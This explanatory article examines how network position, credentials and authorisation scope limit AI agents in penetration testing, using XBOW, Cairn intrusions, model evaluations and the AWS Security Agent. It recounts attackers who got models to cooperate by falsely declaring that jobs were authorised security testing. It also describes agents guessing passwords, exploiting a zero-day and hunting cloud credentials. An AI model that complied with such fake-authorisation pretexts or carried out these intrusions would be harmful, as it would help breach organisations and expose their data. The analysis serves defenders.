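# Access, credentials and network position as limits on AI agents in penetration testing

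## What access means in a penetration test

A penetration test is a time-limited attempt to break into a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find and report weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. Testers use much the same tools and methods as criminals. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, describes most such tests as a search for combinations of weaknesses. One flaw gives the tester a little access, which exposes another flaw, and so on until the tester holds something the owner cares about.

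Researchers have been giving parts of penetration testing to AI agents since about 2023. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. How to interpret the outcome of a test depends on which machines the agent could reach at the start, which accounts it held and which routes it was allowed to try. Without those details, the outcome is weak evidence about the target's security or the agent's skill, though people tend to treat it as a verdict on one or the other. An agent that gets nowhere may have met good defences, may be a poor attacker, or may have had no way to send packets to the target machine.

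### Why a skilled agent may be unable to touch the target

Suppose the target is a payroll server inside a company, and the agent's tools run on a machine on the internet. Four separate limits can stop the agent, and its skill helps with only some of them.

The simplest form of access is reachability, which means that traffic from the agent's tools can get to the server. The payroll server almost certainly has a private address, one from the ranges that organisations reuse internally and that routers on the public internet do not send traffic to. An outsider who learns the address still cannot connect to it directly. A firewall, which passes some kinds of traffic and drops the rest, usually sits at the edge of the network. Staff who work from home get past it with a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted tunnel that gives their laptop a place on the internal network after they log in.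 Many companies also segment that network, dividing it into zones with filters between them, so that even the computer at the reception desk cannot connect to the payroll server.

When a scan finds few weaknesses because it couldn't reach its targets, the result is easy to mistake for good security. Scarfone and colleagues point out that a scan from outside yields far less information than the same scan from inside, because it usually has to pass through the firewall. Worse, they note, a firewall can unintentionally drop part of the scanning traffic, so that a real weakness never shows up in the results. If the traffic also crosses a third party's network, neither the tester nor the owner may know which filters are interfering.

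An attacker can often reach an internal machine indirectly. A mail or web server that is reachable from the internet may also be able to connect to machines deeper in the network, so an attacker who takes it over can send traffic to them. Testers call a captured machine or account a foothold, and moving from it to other machines or accounts in the same network is lateral movement. Skill matters a good deal at this stage, provided the attacker can reach something to break into.

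Once an agent can reach a server, it normally still has to prove its identity with a credential, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Many systems also require a second factor, such as a code on an employee's phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. After login, permissions determine what each account may do, and gaining more permissions than the starting account had is called privilege escalation. An agent with no account may be able to examine little more than the login page, while most of the application sits behind it. A single account may not be enough to test the whole application either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves testing companies under a scheme called CHECK, and NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires them to test web applications with several user roles, because a system may behave differently for users with different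 privileges.

Authorisation differs from both because the barrier may be only a written rule. The scope of a test is the set of systems and methods that the owner has authorised, and a document called the rules of engagement records it. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that an owner who considers a payroll database too critical for a given kind of testing should put its name and address on an exclusion list. The database would then be off limits even if the tester's traffic could reach it. Where part of a system runs on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The *Penetration Test Guidance* of FedRAMP (2022), the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use, rules out testing any asset without explicitly documented permission. Scope can also restrict methods, for instance by forbidding deceptive emails to staff, changes to files, or work during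 business hours. Criminals ignore these restrictions and have no fixed deadline.

The operator of an AI agent can impose the scope by writing it into the agent's instructions or by setting up filters that block traffic to everything else. Filters turn the authorisation limit into a reachability limit, and the agent's log will show failed connections. Such a log is not evidence that the agent would have respected the boundary without the filters.

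The last limit is the agent's own equipment. A language model produces text and has no network position of its own. Network position is the place on a network from which traffic is sent, and it determines what that traffic can reach. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, explain that models gained the ability to call functions supplied by the user, and that agents typically act on their environment through these functions. The scaffold is the software that provides the functions, along with memory and any division of work between several models. An agent's network position therefore depends on where its tools run.

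A model's access can vary widely between research systems. In Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), the agent issued commands over SSH, a standard protocol for encrypted remote login, to a Linux virtual machine that could interact with a simulated company network. The same model with the same instructions would have been an outsider if that virtual machine had been outside a firewall. In PentestGPT, a 2023 system by Deng and colleagues, the model had no machine to run commands on. It proposed commands to a human operator, who ran them, corrected errors along the way and returned the results, so the network position was the operator's.

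Operators usually confine an agent's commands to a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits the damage a mistake can do. The sandbox may lack an internet connection, a browser, or a phone to receive second-factor codes. Some of a model's apparent skill also comes from the tools that developers build around it. In their review of the field, Happe and Cito describe work by Singer and colleagues, who put a layer of simplified tools between the model and a multi-stage network. With that layer, smaller models could carry out attacks successfully, and larger models improved.

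Removing one of these limits does little if another remains. To log in to a server as administrator, for example, an agent needs both the password and a network route to the server.

### Kinds of test

The standard types of penetration test differ mostly in which limits the owner lifts in advance.

An external test starts outside the organisation's security perimeter, usually on the internet. In Scarfone and colleagues' outsider scenario, testers receive little more than a list of target addresses, and they begin with public records and web pages. An internal test starts behind the perimeter. The testers act as a trusted insider or as an attacker who has already breached it, normally with a general user's access and sometimes with an administrator's. If an owner wants both tests, the external one should usually come first, because testers who have seen the inside know things that an outside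 attacker would not.

Testers can run an internal test remotely. According to the security consultancy TrustedSec, they usually work through a small computer that they ship to the client, which connects back to the testers' office over an encrypted channel. The test is internal because that computer is inside the client's network, even if the tester is in another country. The same would be true if an AI agent's commands ran on that computer.

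Whether a tester has a login is separate from the tester's network position. Someone testing a web application from the public internet might have no account, an ordinary customer's account or an administrator's account. Under the NCSC scheme, the testing company has to make sure before the start date that the customer has met its requirements, which may include creating test accounts and issuing certificates. FedRAMP requires more access for cloud services. Testers who try to break from a customer's area into the provider's management systems do so with the highest permissions any customer can hold. They also receive two complete customer environments so that they can try to get from one customer's data to another's, which would be hard to even start without an account.

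The "box" terms describe a separate matter, how much the tester knows about the target beforehand. In a black-box test the tester has no inside knowledge and must first work out where the systems are, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Controller's advice on payment-card testing. In a white-box test the tester has full knowledge, such as source code and network diagrams. A grey-box test falls between the two, and VikingCloud, a security vendor, puts most payment-card tests in this category. Scarfone and colleagues apply the terms more narrowly, to software. In their usage, white-box techniques work from source code, black-box techniques work on the compiled program, and grey-box testing mixes the two. They consider white-box testing more efficient for finding flaws in custom applications, though it misses flaws that arise between components or during installation.

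Knowledge of a system is separate from access to it. A tester may have all the source code but no route to the running system, or may be on the internal network without knowing what is on it. Everyday usage blurs this distinction. People say "black-box" to mean an external test with no credentials, and they often call a test grey-box because the tester has an account.

An assumed breach test begins from a foothold inside the target, on the premise that an attacker will eventually get one. According to Happe and Cito's paper on enterprise networks, the tester usually starts inside a company's network and tries to become the administrator with the highest permissions there. The network very often runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, machines and permissions. Testers start inside so that they have more time to find out what an intruder could do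 next. Happe and Cito place this kind of test between a vulnerability scan and a red-team exercise. A vulnerability scan checks a narrow target, often a single system, for many known weaknesses and typically does not exploit them. A red-team exercise targets the whole company and pursues one goal that the customer has named. It often begins outside with an attempt to deceive staff, and the testers try to keep the defenders from noticing them.

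An assumed breach test leaves out initial access, the step in which an attacker first gets into a network or account from outside. Under the NCSC standard, testers playing an internal attacker try to gain extra privileges for an identity that is "assumed or gained". From that point on, the work is the same whether the testers gained the account themselves or the customer supplied it, although people who run tests on banks and government bodies disagree about how realistic a supplied account is.

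### From a foothold to the overall risk

A short formula shows what each kind of test measures. Let $G$ be the event that an outside attacker reaches the goal, for instance control of the payroll server, and let $F_1, F_2, \dots$ be the possible footholds. Then

$$P(G) = \sum_i P(F_i) \cdot P(G \mid F_i)$$

An attacker's chance of reaching the goal can be estimated by multiplying the chance of gaining each foothold by the chance of reaching the goal from it, then adding up the results. The sum is exact if the attacker needs a foothold to reach the goal and the footholds are mutually exclusive, which they are if only the first foothold the attacker gains is counted.

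In a hypothetical company, attackers can get in only through an internet-facing server or a staff laptop. They can take over the laptop only by phishing, which means sending a deceptive message that gets someone to give up a password or run a program.

| Way in | Chance of gaining it | Chance of reaching the goal from it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing server | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
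| Staff laptop | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Total | | | 0.19 |

An outside attacker therefore succeeds about one time in five. Now consider what different tests of the same company would find. An assumed breach test that begins on the laptop succeeds with chance 0.6, about three times the true figure. That number is correct as an answer to "what happens once a laptop falls?", and it overstates the risk only if someone reads it as the chance of a successful attack from outside. An external test that forbids phishing leaves only the server route, so it succeeds with chance 0.01, a nineteenth of the true figure. (A test that began on the server would give 0.2, which is almost right, by pure luck.)

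Where the test starts also affects what the owner repairs. If the external testers find the way through the server and the company closes it completely, the total falls from 0.19 to 0.18. If the company instead halves the chance of getting from a laptop to the goal, from 0.6 to 0.3, the total falls to 0.10. The external test without phishing does not reveal that the second repair is the one worth paying for.

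Each chance in the table can itself be the product of other chances. In the invented company, the 0.30 for the laptop might be a 0.5 chance that the message gets past the filters multiplied by a 0.6 chance that somebody then falls for it. FedRAMP requires a phishing test in which the cloud provider lets the testers' emails through its spam filters unaltered, because the aim is to test the users and not the email security. Such a test would measure only the 0.6. The guidance also has testers bypass web application firewalls, which shows how strong the application is by itself but gives little indication of how often an attacker would reach it.

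Real owners do not know these numbers this precisely. They can roughly estimate the chance of gaining a foothold from records of past intrusions and phishing exercises, and what follows from assumed breach tests. Entries may also overlap. If the two routes in the example were independent and an attacker could try both, the total would be $1 - 0.99 \times 0.82$, or about 0.188. That is close to the sum of 0.19 because the products are small, but the gap would widen if entry were more likely. The formula is still useful because it shows which factor a test measured and which one someone assumed.

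Each of these chances also depends on who is attacking and for how long, as well as on the company. An AI agent's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its starting position. If the attacker in the example were an agent, the same agent would score 0.6 from the laptop and 0.01 from the internet with phishing forbidden. Two agents can be compared only if they have the same starting position and tools. To find out whether a company has become safer since last year, testers also have to keep the attacker the same.

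### What a clean report means

A clean report means the testers found no path to the goal from their starting point, using the permitted methods, in the time they had. In the invented company, the external test without phishing would come back clean 99 times in 100. Despite flawless testing and an accurate report, an attacker free to use phishing would still get through about one time in five. Even the assumed breach test on the laptop would come back clean four times in ten.

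Scarfone and colleagues write that testing does not give a comprehensive evaluation of an organisation's security, and that its scope is often narrow because resources, especially time, are limited. They add that when testers work on a copy of a system to avoid disrupting the real one, differences between the two can hide weaknesses. An assessment also describes security at only one point in time, and the next software update may make its findings out of date.

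Running an AI agent repeatedly gives only limited evidence of what it cannot do. An agent with a 26% chance of success per run would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures from the same start cannot confidently rule out a one-in-four chance of success. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but an agent may well miss the same thing every time. Repeated runs also test only the position from which the agent started, so even a thousand failures from the internet carry almost no information about what it could do from the laptop.

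Official schemes address the problem mainly by requiring testers to record what they did not try. A CHECK report has to identify which hosts or address ranges were in and out of scope, any change to those boundaries during the test, and any other customer restriction that affected the work. If the customer excludes a critical component, NCSC expects the testing company to assess it by other means, for example by comparing its version and patch numbers with known vulnerabilities. British government guidance for digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, calls for a scope that covers the whole system and not only the software. FedRAMP is the strictest of these. Testers have to justify every omitted route in both the plan and the report, and they may record a provider's refusal to allow a route as a high-risk finding, so that an untested route is not counted as posing no risk.

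## Starting from the public internet with no account: bug bounties and real intrusions

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to reward outsiders who find and report flaws in its systems. The online platform HackerOne hosts bug bounties for many organisations, along with vulnerability disclosure programmes, which take reports but usually pay nothing. Participants start with about as little access as a tester can have. They work over the internet against systems anyone can reach, with no account except the kind any visitor can register. A criminal breaking in from outside starts with the same access but ignores the programme's rules. During 2026, criminals and spies repeatedly used AI agents to break in this way.

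### XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW is a security company whose agent, also called XBOW, tests web applications. The company first tried the agent on practice puzzles, on its own benchmark of 104 scenarios (Waisman, 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne*), and in white-box tests of open-source programs, where the agent could read the source code. On HackerOne, the agent had no inside knowledge, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*.

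HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so the agent did not have to break into any particular organisation. XBOW's staff built software to choose among them. The software scored each site on signals such as its visible protections, its login forms and the number of endpoints (addresses where an application accepts requests) that an outsider could reach. It also grouped near-identical copies of a site so that the agent would not test the same site twice.

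Programme rules restricted XBOW in several ways. One programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow automatic scanners. Others excluded flaws in third-party software, or whole classes of flaw such as cache poisoning (getting a site to store a tampered page and serve it to other visitors). To comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, XBOW's security team reviewed the reports before filing them, although the company describes the findings as fully automated.

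XBOW filed nearly 1,060 reports. The outcomes it published add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the programme | 130 |
| Triaged (mostly acknowledged but not fixed) | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Programmes had therefore accepted 433 reports as new, about 49% of the 886 they had decided on. Counting duplicates, which normally describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first, raises the share to 72%. XBOW also writes that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real issue, but its own counts contradict this. Some of the rejected reports probably did describe real flaws, since many of the "informative" ones came from programmes with exclusions that would not matter to a criminal, such as third-party software or certain classes of flaw.

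In June 2025 XBOW's agent reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, with a score nearly 25% above the closest human's, TechSpot reported. HackerOne ranks participants by the number and severity of the flaws they find, which rewards volume. Suppose an agent has time to try 10,000 sites and succeeds at 2% of them, while a human has time for 100 and succeeds at 20%. The agent finds a flaw at 200 sites and the human at 20, so the agent ranks far higher, even though the human is more likely to find a flaw at any one site. XBOW did not publish how many sites its agent tried without finding a flaw, so nobody outside the company can work out its success rate per site.

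Most of the flaws also would not have given an attacker a foothold. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of the submitted flaws critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 ratings are about twice the number of accepted reports, so many must belong to duplicates, rejected reports or reports still under review. A medium-severity flaw in a web page might expose some data or let an attacker tamper with what another visitor sees. Bounty hunters normally stop once they have proved a flaw exists, so the leaderboard doesn't measure what the agent could have done next inside a company's network.

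The ranking does show that by mid-2025 an agent could find many flaws in live systems from outside, with humans checking the output. It is weak evidence of what agents can do now. In August 2025 Waisman announced that XBOW had also come first globally for the second quarter and would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. The company turned to testing customers' software before release and kept HackerOne for trying out experimental capabilities.

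### Cairn and the university servers

Cairn is an open-source framework that coordinates AI agents. Its developer describes it as a general problem-solving engine, but it has become known for hacking. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that the operator gives each project a starting point and a goal. The agents then alternate between deciding what to try next and recording their discoveries on a shared board, where the operator can also leave hints. In an intrusion, the starting point is often just a domain name or an internet address, so the agents begin as outsiders unless the operator supplies more.

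Amazon has given the most detailed account of such a campaign. On 10 September 2026, its threat researchers found a Cairn server left open on the internet and could read the operator's prompts and the agents' history (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). The campaign had started two days earlier against universities in East Asia. The operator, whom Amazon links to China, supplied a list of addresses and told the agents to "obtain shell access" (the ability to run commands on a server).

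At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions without success on a server with a database that accepted connections without a password. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) describes attempts to abuse the database's own features and to exploit a well-known older flaw in another service on the machine. The agents found a neighbouring service that they could trick into sending requests for them, and they used it to map part of the internal network. This extended their reach, but they still had no credentials, and none of the passwords they guessed for internal services worked.

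The agents also tried to guess credentials. They collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on targets that included the campus portal and a VPN server. A valid VPN login might have put them on the internal network, but none of the combinations worked.

They finally got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program that researchers use to label medical scans. It had a path traversal flaw, which lets someone read or write files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Amazon assesses with high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, meaning no warning or fix had been published when the agents used it. The agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and in a later session they gained full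 administrator rights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the US government has since told federal agencies to patch the flaw.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* that MONAI Label runs without any login by default and that exploiting the flaw required no account. The agents never obtained the password they had spent hours looking for, but they didn't need one to attack this program, which ran on a server that accepted traffic from the internet. If the university had put the program behind its VPN, the agents could not have reached the flaw from where they started, and the campaign might have ended as a day of failed attempts.

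The human operator intervened in one later session, giving the agents a tunnel into a second university's network and directing them to attack other machines there. Amazon's analysts believe the attacker had used the same zero-day to break into a server at that university and set up the tunnel. From then on the agents' traffic came from inside the network, so anything they achieved there is evidence about an internal starting position. This change does not appear in the prompt that launched the campaign.

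### How often Cairn's agents got in

A second set of intrusions suggests that agents often don't need a new flaw. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, traced 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that the attackers broke into or took data from 10 of these organisations, and that they often gave the agents just a domain name and a short statement of the goal. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

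Agents got into several of the targets through weak account controls. At an industry standards body, they tried likely passwords across many accounts and obtained dozens of valid logins. At a US teachers' union, a flaw in account creation let them produce valid sessions, and the framework's log recorded access to more than a million member records. At a semiconductor company, a guessed password let them create new administrator accounts. A registration page open to anyone exposed about 500 user records from a defence-policy programme. Outsiders can sometimes create their own account, and a badly designed application may give that account far more access than the application's owner intended.

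The figure of 10 out of 19 combines outcomes as different as control of a company's administrator accounts and a leak of 500 records. It also includes targets that the attackers tried more than once, apparently switching to a stronger model when a weaker one failed. In at least one operation, against a semiconductor supplier, the attackers' task for the agents already included VPN gateway addresses and shared group passwords for several sites, which somebody must have gathered beforehand. Counting that operation as an outsider's attack would credit the agents with someone else's work.

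The attackers also faked authorisation. They added a statement that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation generated a file declaring that the client had approved the work. Neither of the two Chinese model families they used, GLM and DeepSeek, refused. Written permission limits what a legitimate tester may do, but here the false claim of permission helped the attackers get the models to cooperate.

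Success was much rarer in a larger and less selective campaign. Snorre, of the security company NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels open on the internet that were probably in criminal use. A single group ran over 1,100 attack projects across 14 of them, mainly to get lasting access to online shops and payment systems. NorForge counted more than 1,200 attempts and more than 100 breached sites, at about $5 a project, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). Because both totals are minimums, they give only a rough ratio of one breach in twelve attempts, or about $60 per breached site. A criminal who doesn't mind which shops are breached can accept a low success rate, much as XBOW could when it chose among HackerOne's targets.

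Amazon and NorForge learned of these campaigns because operators had left their control panels open. More careful operators are missing from the record, and their success rate may be higher or lower. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels and assumed that such groups know how to secure their own.

Perplexity, an AI search company, disclosed a failed attack by an agent running on Cairn between late October and early November 2026. The agent was looking for cloud credentials that would give it access to advanced AI models. Faisal (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials*, reports that it created disposable accounts and used them to probe the company's systems, first quietly and then at high volume. Perplexity says it blocked every probe, and it found evidence that the same attacker had breached two other companies.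 Because the agent had accounts and could reach the service, its failure is somewhat better evidence about Perplexity's defences than a failure at the login page would be, though it doesn't show what the agent could have done with an employee's account.

On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about Cairn and similar frameworks after responding to "numerous incidents". *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that these frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, though they make attacks faster and broader. Unit 42 reached a similar conclusion. The MONAI Label case is a partial exception because the agents found a flaw that defenders could not have patched in advance, but CISA's first recommendation, to put fewer systems directly on the internet, would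 still have helped.

### A ransom attack in under ten hours

Unit 42 also published *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), a first-hand account of a ransom attack on an enterprise network in which agents did most of their work after entry. The attacker broke in through a public API endpoint (an API is an interface through which programs exchange requests and data), opened a tunnel into the network and deployed an agent to map it. Agents then searched the company's source code, took powerful credentials and obtained the master keys to its cloud AI systems.

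The attack took less than 10 hours and, according to Cruz and colleagues, required no zero-day. They estimate that human operators would normally need around two weeks for work on this scale. The agents also left an 80-page report on the company's security, with dozens of exploited findings.

It is less clear how much the agents contributed to getting in. In the account, "the actor" breaches the endpoint, and the agents start work afterward. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier models, and the investigators found supporting signs, such as parallel calls to several AI models. But the ten-hour figure mostly measures how quickly agents can get from a foothold to the goal, not how long an agent needs to break into a company from the internet.

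### Finding a flaw and reaching it

In the entry attempts above, an agent needs both a flaw it can exploit and a network path to the machine that has the flaw. Laboratory tests often provide the path in advance, which makes it easier to see how good a model is at finding and exploiting flaws.

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built from current software and hardware with no planted flaws. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The solve rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty group. In a separate set of tasks, Astra scored 52% on evasion, hardly better than Sol's 51%. This small gain may matter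 a good deal in a real network, where defenders can remove an intruder they notice.

Astra's discoveries included a zero-day in a widely used open-source database system. The model wrote an exploit that runs commands with the database server's permissions. But Irregular specifies that the attacker needs network access to a vulnerable server. Most company databases are on internal networks, so an outsider with this exploit still has to find an exposed server or first gain a foothold in the internal network.

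The effect on risk can be worked out with invented numbers. In terms of the foothold formula, the chance of taking over a server is the chance of reaching it multiplied by the chance of exploiting it once reached:

$$P(F) = P(R) \cdot P(E \mid R)$$

Suppose 4% of companies leave their database reachable from the internet, and the new flaw raises an attacker's chance of exploiting a reachable database from 10% to 90%. An attacker already on a part of the network that can reach the database gets that full increase. For an outsider facing a randomly chosen company, the chance rises only from 0.4% to 3.6%. Both attackers become nine times as likely to succeed, but the outsider still fails more than 96% of the time.

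The university campaign shows the opposite shortage. There the agents could reach a database that did not even ask for a password, and they spent 16 hours without finding a way to run commands through it. A working zero-day in that particular product might have let them in almost at once. Better models will therefore make each exposed server more dangerous, while a server that attackers cannot reach gains some protection however good the models are. (That protection disappears if the barrier fails, as it did when a setup error opened the inner network of Zero Energy, a UK test range.)

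Irregular's two other examples also depend on conditions. Astra used a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to run code, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. A complete attack under ordinary settings would need another flaw to escape it. On a phone, Astra found a way for an app to change or delete text messages without the proper permission, but the app must already have permission to read them, and an attacker would first have to get it onto the phone.

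OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra built a complete browser attack that escaped the sandbox, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. OpenAI therefore placed the model at the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale. Irregular, which ran different tests, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's result is strong evidence that the model can defeat well-protected software. Both attacks still depend on a starting position, because the first needs somebody's browser to open the attacker's file and the second needs an account on the machine. OpenAI's description of the Critical level includes this condition, as it covers what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

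### Ways in that an external test leaves out

Real attackers combine exploited flaws with stolen or guessed credentials and with deception. The mix varies between groups and can change over time. CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, has described a Russian state campaign in which misconfigured devices at the edge of customers' networks became the main way in, while the exploitation of flaws declined. He also described a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise over 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. A firewall has to face the internet to do its job, so its owner cannot simply move it out of attackers' reach.

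A scoped external test usually lets testers look for flaws and misconfigurations in the listed systems. Many owners limit or forbid password guessing, because thousands of attempts can lock out staff or overload a service. They also commonly rule out phishing, though FedRAMP requires it for US federal cloud services. Passwords stolen by criminals are generally off limits too. A tester who finds an employee's password in a leaked collection would normally report it and ask before logging in, because logging in could expose private data. Testing a supplier's systems requires the supplier's consent. A Cairn operator can try all of these routes, and the agents in the cases above made heavy use of password guessing.

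These exclusions matter a lot for cloud systems, because their management interfaces are often reachable from anywhere and a valid key may be all an attacker needs. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traces an agent-run intrusion through eight identities in four Amazon cloud accounts over 16 days. A tester who has no account and may not use a stolen one cannot measure how far an intruder would get with any of those identities unless the owner supplies an account for the test.

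## Testing a web application that needs a login: the AWS Security Agent

The AWS Security Agent is a commercial service that uses AI agents to test web applications, and customers can give the agents accounts to log in with. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched it as a preview in December 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026. AWS now sells it as Continuum for penetration testing, part of a larger product called AWS Continuum, though much of the documentation still uses the old name. During setup, the customer supplies each kind of access separately.

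### What the customer supplies

Customers first have to prove that they control the target's domain name. AWS's *Enable penetration test* says that, for a public website, the customer can either add a code to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, or place a file containing the code on the website. For an application on a private network, AWS checks only that the name leads to a private address. If the application depends on other companies' servers, AWS makes the customer responsible for getting permission to test them.

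The customer then sets the scope, as described in AWS's *Create a penetration test*, by listing the addresses to test. They can exclude certain paths, such as a function that deletes records, or whole types of flaw. They can also list outside services, such as a payment provider, that the agents may visit but not attack. AWS says its network blocks requests to any other address, so the scope works largely as a limit on what the agents can reach. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) describes weaknesses that a researcher found in the ownership checks, the agent's privileges and its handling of sensitive data, and recommends enforcing scope outside the model.

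If the application is on a private network, the agents also need a route to it. The customer picks a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS, and the part of it where the agents' tools will run. This does the same job as the small computer that human testers ship to a client's office. The network's firewall rules must still allow the agents' traffic. Since February 2026, AWS has let a company share a private network from one of its AWS accounts with an agent in another. The company can't share stored passwords this way, so it may still have to copy the password after setting up the route.

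Login details are optional, but without them the agents can test only public pages and interfaces, according to AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing*. Source code and design documents, which help the agents understand the application, are optional too.

AWS recommends testing a pre-production copy of the application, because even careful tests can have unexpected effects. Most runs finish within 16 hours. AWS charges $50 per task-hour, which is not the same as an hour of running time. Customers have been able to cap task-hours since August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*. A run that reaches the cap stops and keeps its findings so far. AWS does not guarantee that the agents will discover every important part of an application, and it warns that findings can vary between runs. A report may therefore have few findings because the cap was low or the agents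 missed a page. AWS describes the service as "not a professional penetration testing service" and suggests that security professionals review and extend its findings.

### Logging in and staying logged in

An agent can fail at any step of logging in to a web application, and some of these failures make the application look safer than it is.

The agent first has to find the login page, put the username and password in the right fields and submit them. For this, AWS uses a sign-in component that combines a language model with fixed rules and works through a web browser. Customers can add written instructions for unusual logins, such as those that take several pages.

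If the login works, the server normally gives the browser a session token, a long random value that the browser sends with every later request to identify the user. The session may end because the token expires, the agent clicks "log out" while exploring, or the application reacts to suspicious requests. The agent is then logged out, so its tests of protected pages fail, and the log looks much like that of an application with good access control. If a session ended 30 minutes into a 16-hour run and the agent didn't notice, it would spend about 97% of the run logged out.

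To catch this, an agent can regularly request a page that only a logged-in user should see and look for something specific to the account, such as the user's name. If that is missing, the agent should log in again and repeat everything it has done since the last successful check. In its description, AWS says its component maintains the session but doesn't explain how it detects that a session has ended.

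The same check can show whether a login worked. Web servers label each response with a status code, and code 200 means roughly "here is the page". Many applications respond to a wrong password by showing the login page again, with code 200. Others redirect the browser to a different page whether the login succeeded or failed, and only the destination differs. An agent that checks the code but doesn't read the final page can mistake a failed login for a successful one, as ARTEMIS, the agent in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), sometimes did.

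With single sign-on, the application redirects the browser to a second website, an identity provider such as Okta, which checks who the user is and sends the browser back with proof that the application can verify. AWS customers have to list the provider among the sites that the agents may visit but not test. If they forget, the network block stops the login and a correct password seems to fail. One page of the documentation lists OAuth, a protocol behind many single sign-on systems, as unsupported and another lists it as supported, so customers would have to try it to find out whether it works.

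Second factors are harder to automate, but the AWS agents can handle authenticator codes, the short numbers that a phone app generates. The app and the server share a secret, and each computes the current code from that secret and the time. If the customer gives the agents a copy of the secret, the agents can compute the same codes.

Since 6 August 2026, the agents can also use login codes and links sent by email. The customer sets up a rule that forwards these messages to an address AWS generates for the agents. AWS previously treated applications with this kind of login as out of scope because the agents could not receive the messages. For these customers, an email rule can extend testing from the login page to the whole application without any improvement in the model.

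The documentation lists text messages, push notifications and hardware keys as unsupported. An owner who relies on one of these could create a test account with a different second factor. The agents could then test the application behind the login, but not the second factor that real customers use.

### Why one account is not enough

Once logged in, an agent can look for broken access control, where an application lets users see or do things that should be off limits to them. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an invoicing application. A customer whose invoice is number 1041 changes the number in the page's address to 1042, and a colleague's invoice appears. The server checks that the customer is logged in but not whose invoice it is.

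To test for this properly, an agent needs accounts for two customers, A and B. It logs in as B, opens one of B's invoices and notes its number and contents. Then it logs in as A, confirms that the invoice is not on A's list, and requests it by number. If B's invoice comes back, the application has the flaw. The agent should also request the invoice without logging in, because an invoice that anyone can open indicates a different mistake.

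*AuthProbe* (2026), which presents a testing tool for recruitment systems, defines the flaw in nearly the same way. In symbols, let $L(u)$ be the set of objects that the application lists for user $u$, and let $R(u, o)$ be what it returns when $u$ requests object $o$. The flaw exists if there is a user $a$ and an object $o$ such that

$$o \notin L(a) \quad \text{and} \quad R(a, o) = o$$

The tool has to confirm that the response contains the victim's object, because some applications refuse a request with a generic page and a success code. An agent that has already seen B's invoice can do this easily. But the definition depends on the application's own lists being right. If A's list wrongly includes B's invoices, the test will treat them as A's and miss the flaw. The test could also raise a false alarm over an invoice that B deliberately shared with A through a link.

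With only A's account, an agent could still try nearby invoice numbers, and an invoice with a stranger's name on it would be strong evidence of a flaw. But a test copy may have no other customers, and on the live site the agent would be opening a real person's invoice. Guessing also fails if the application uses long random identifiers. An agent that also has B's account can copy the identifier from there and test whether the server checks ownership, although a real attacker would still have to obtain the identifier. Kaur describes cases in which another part of the application leaks it.

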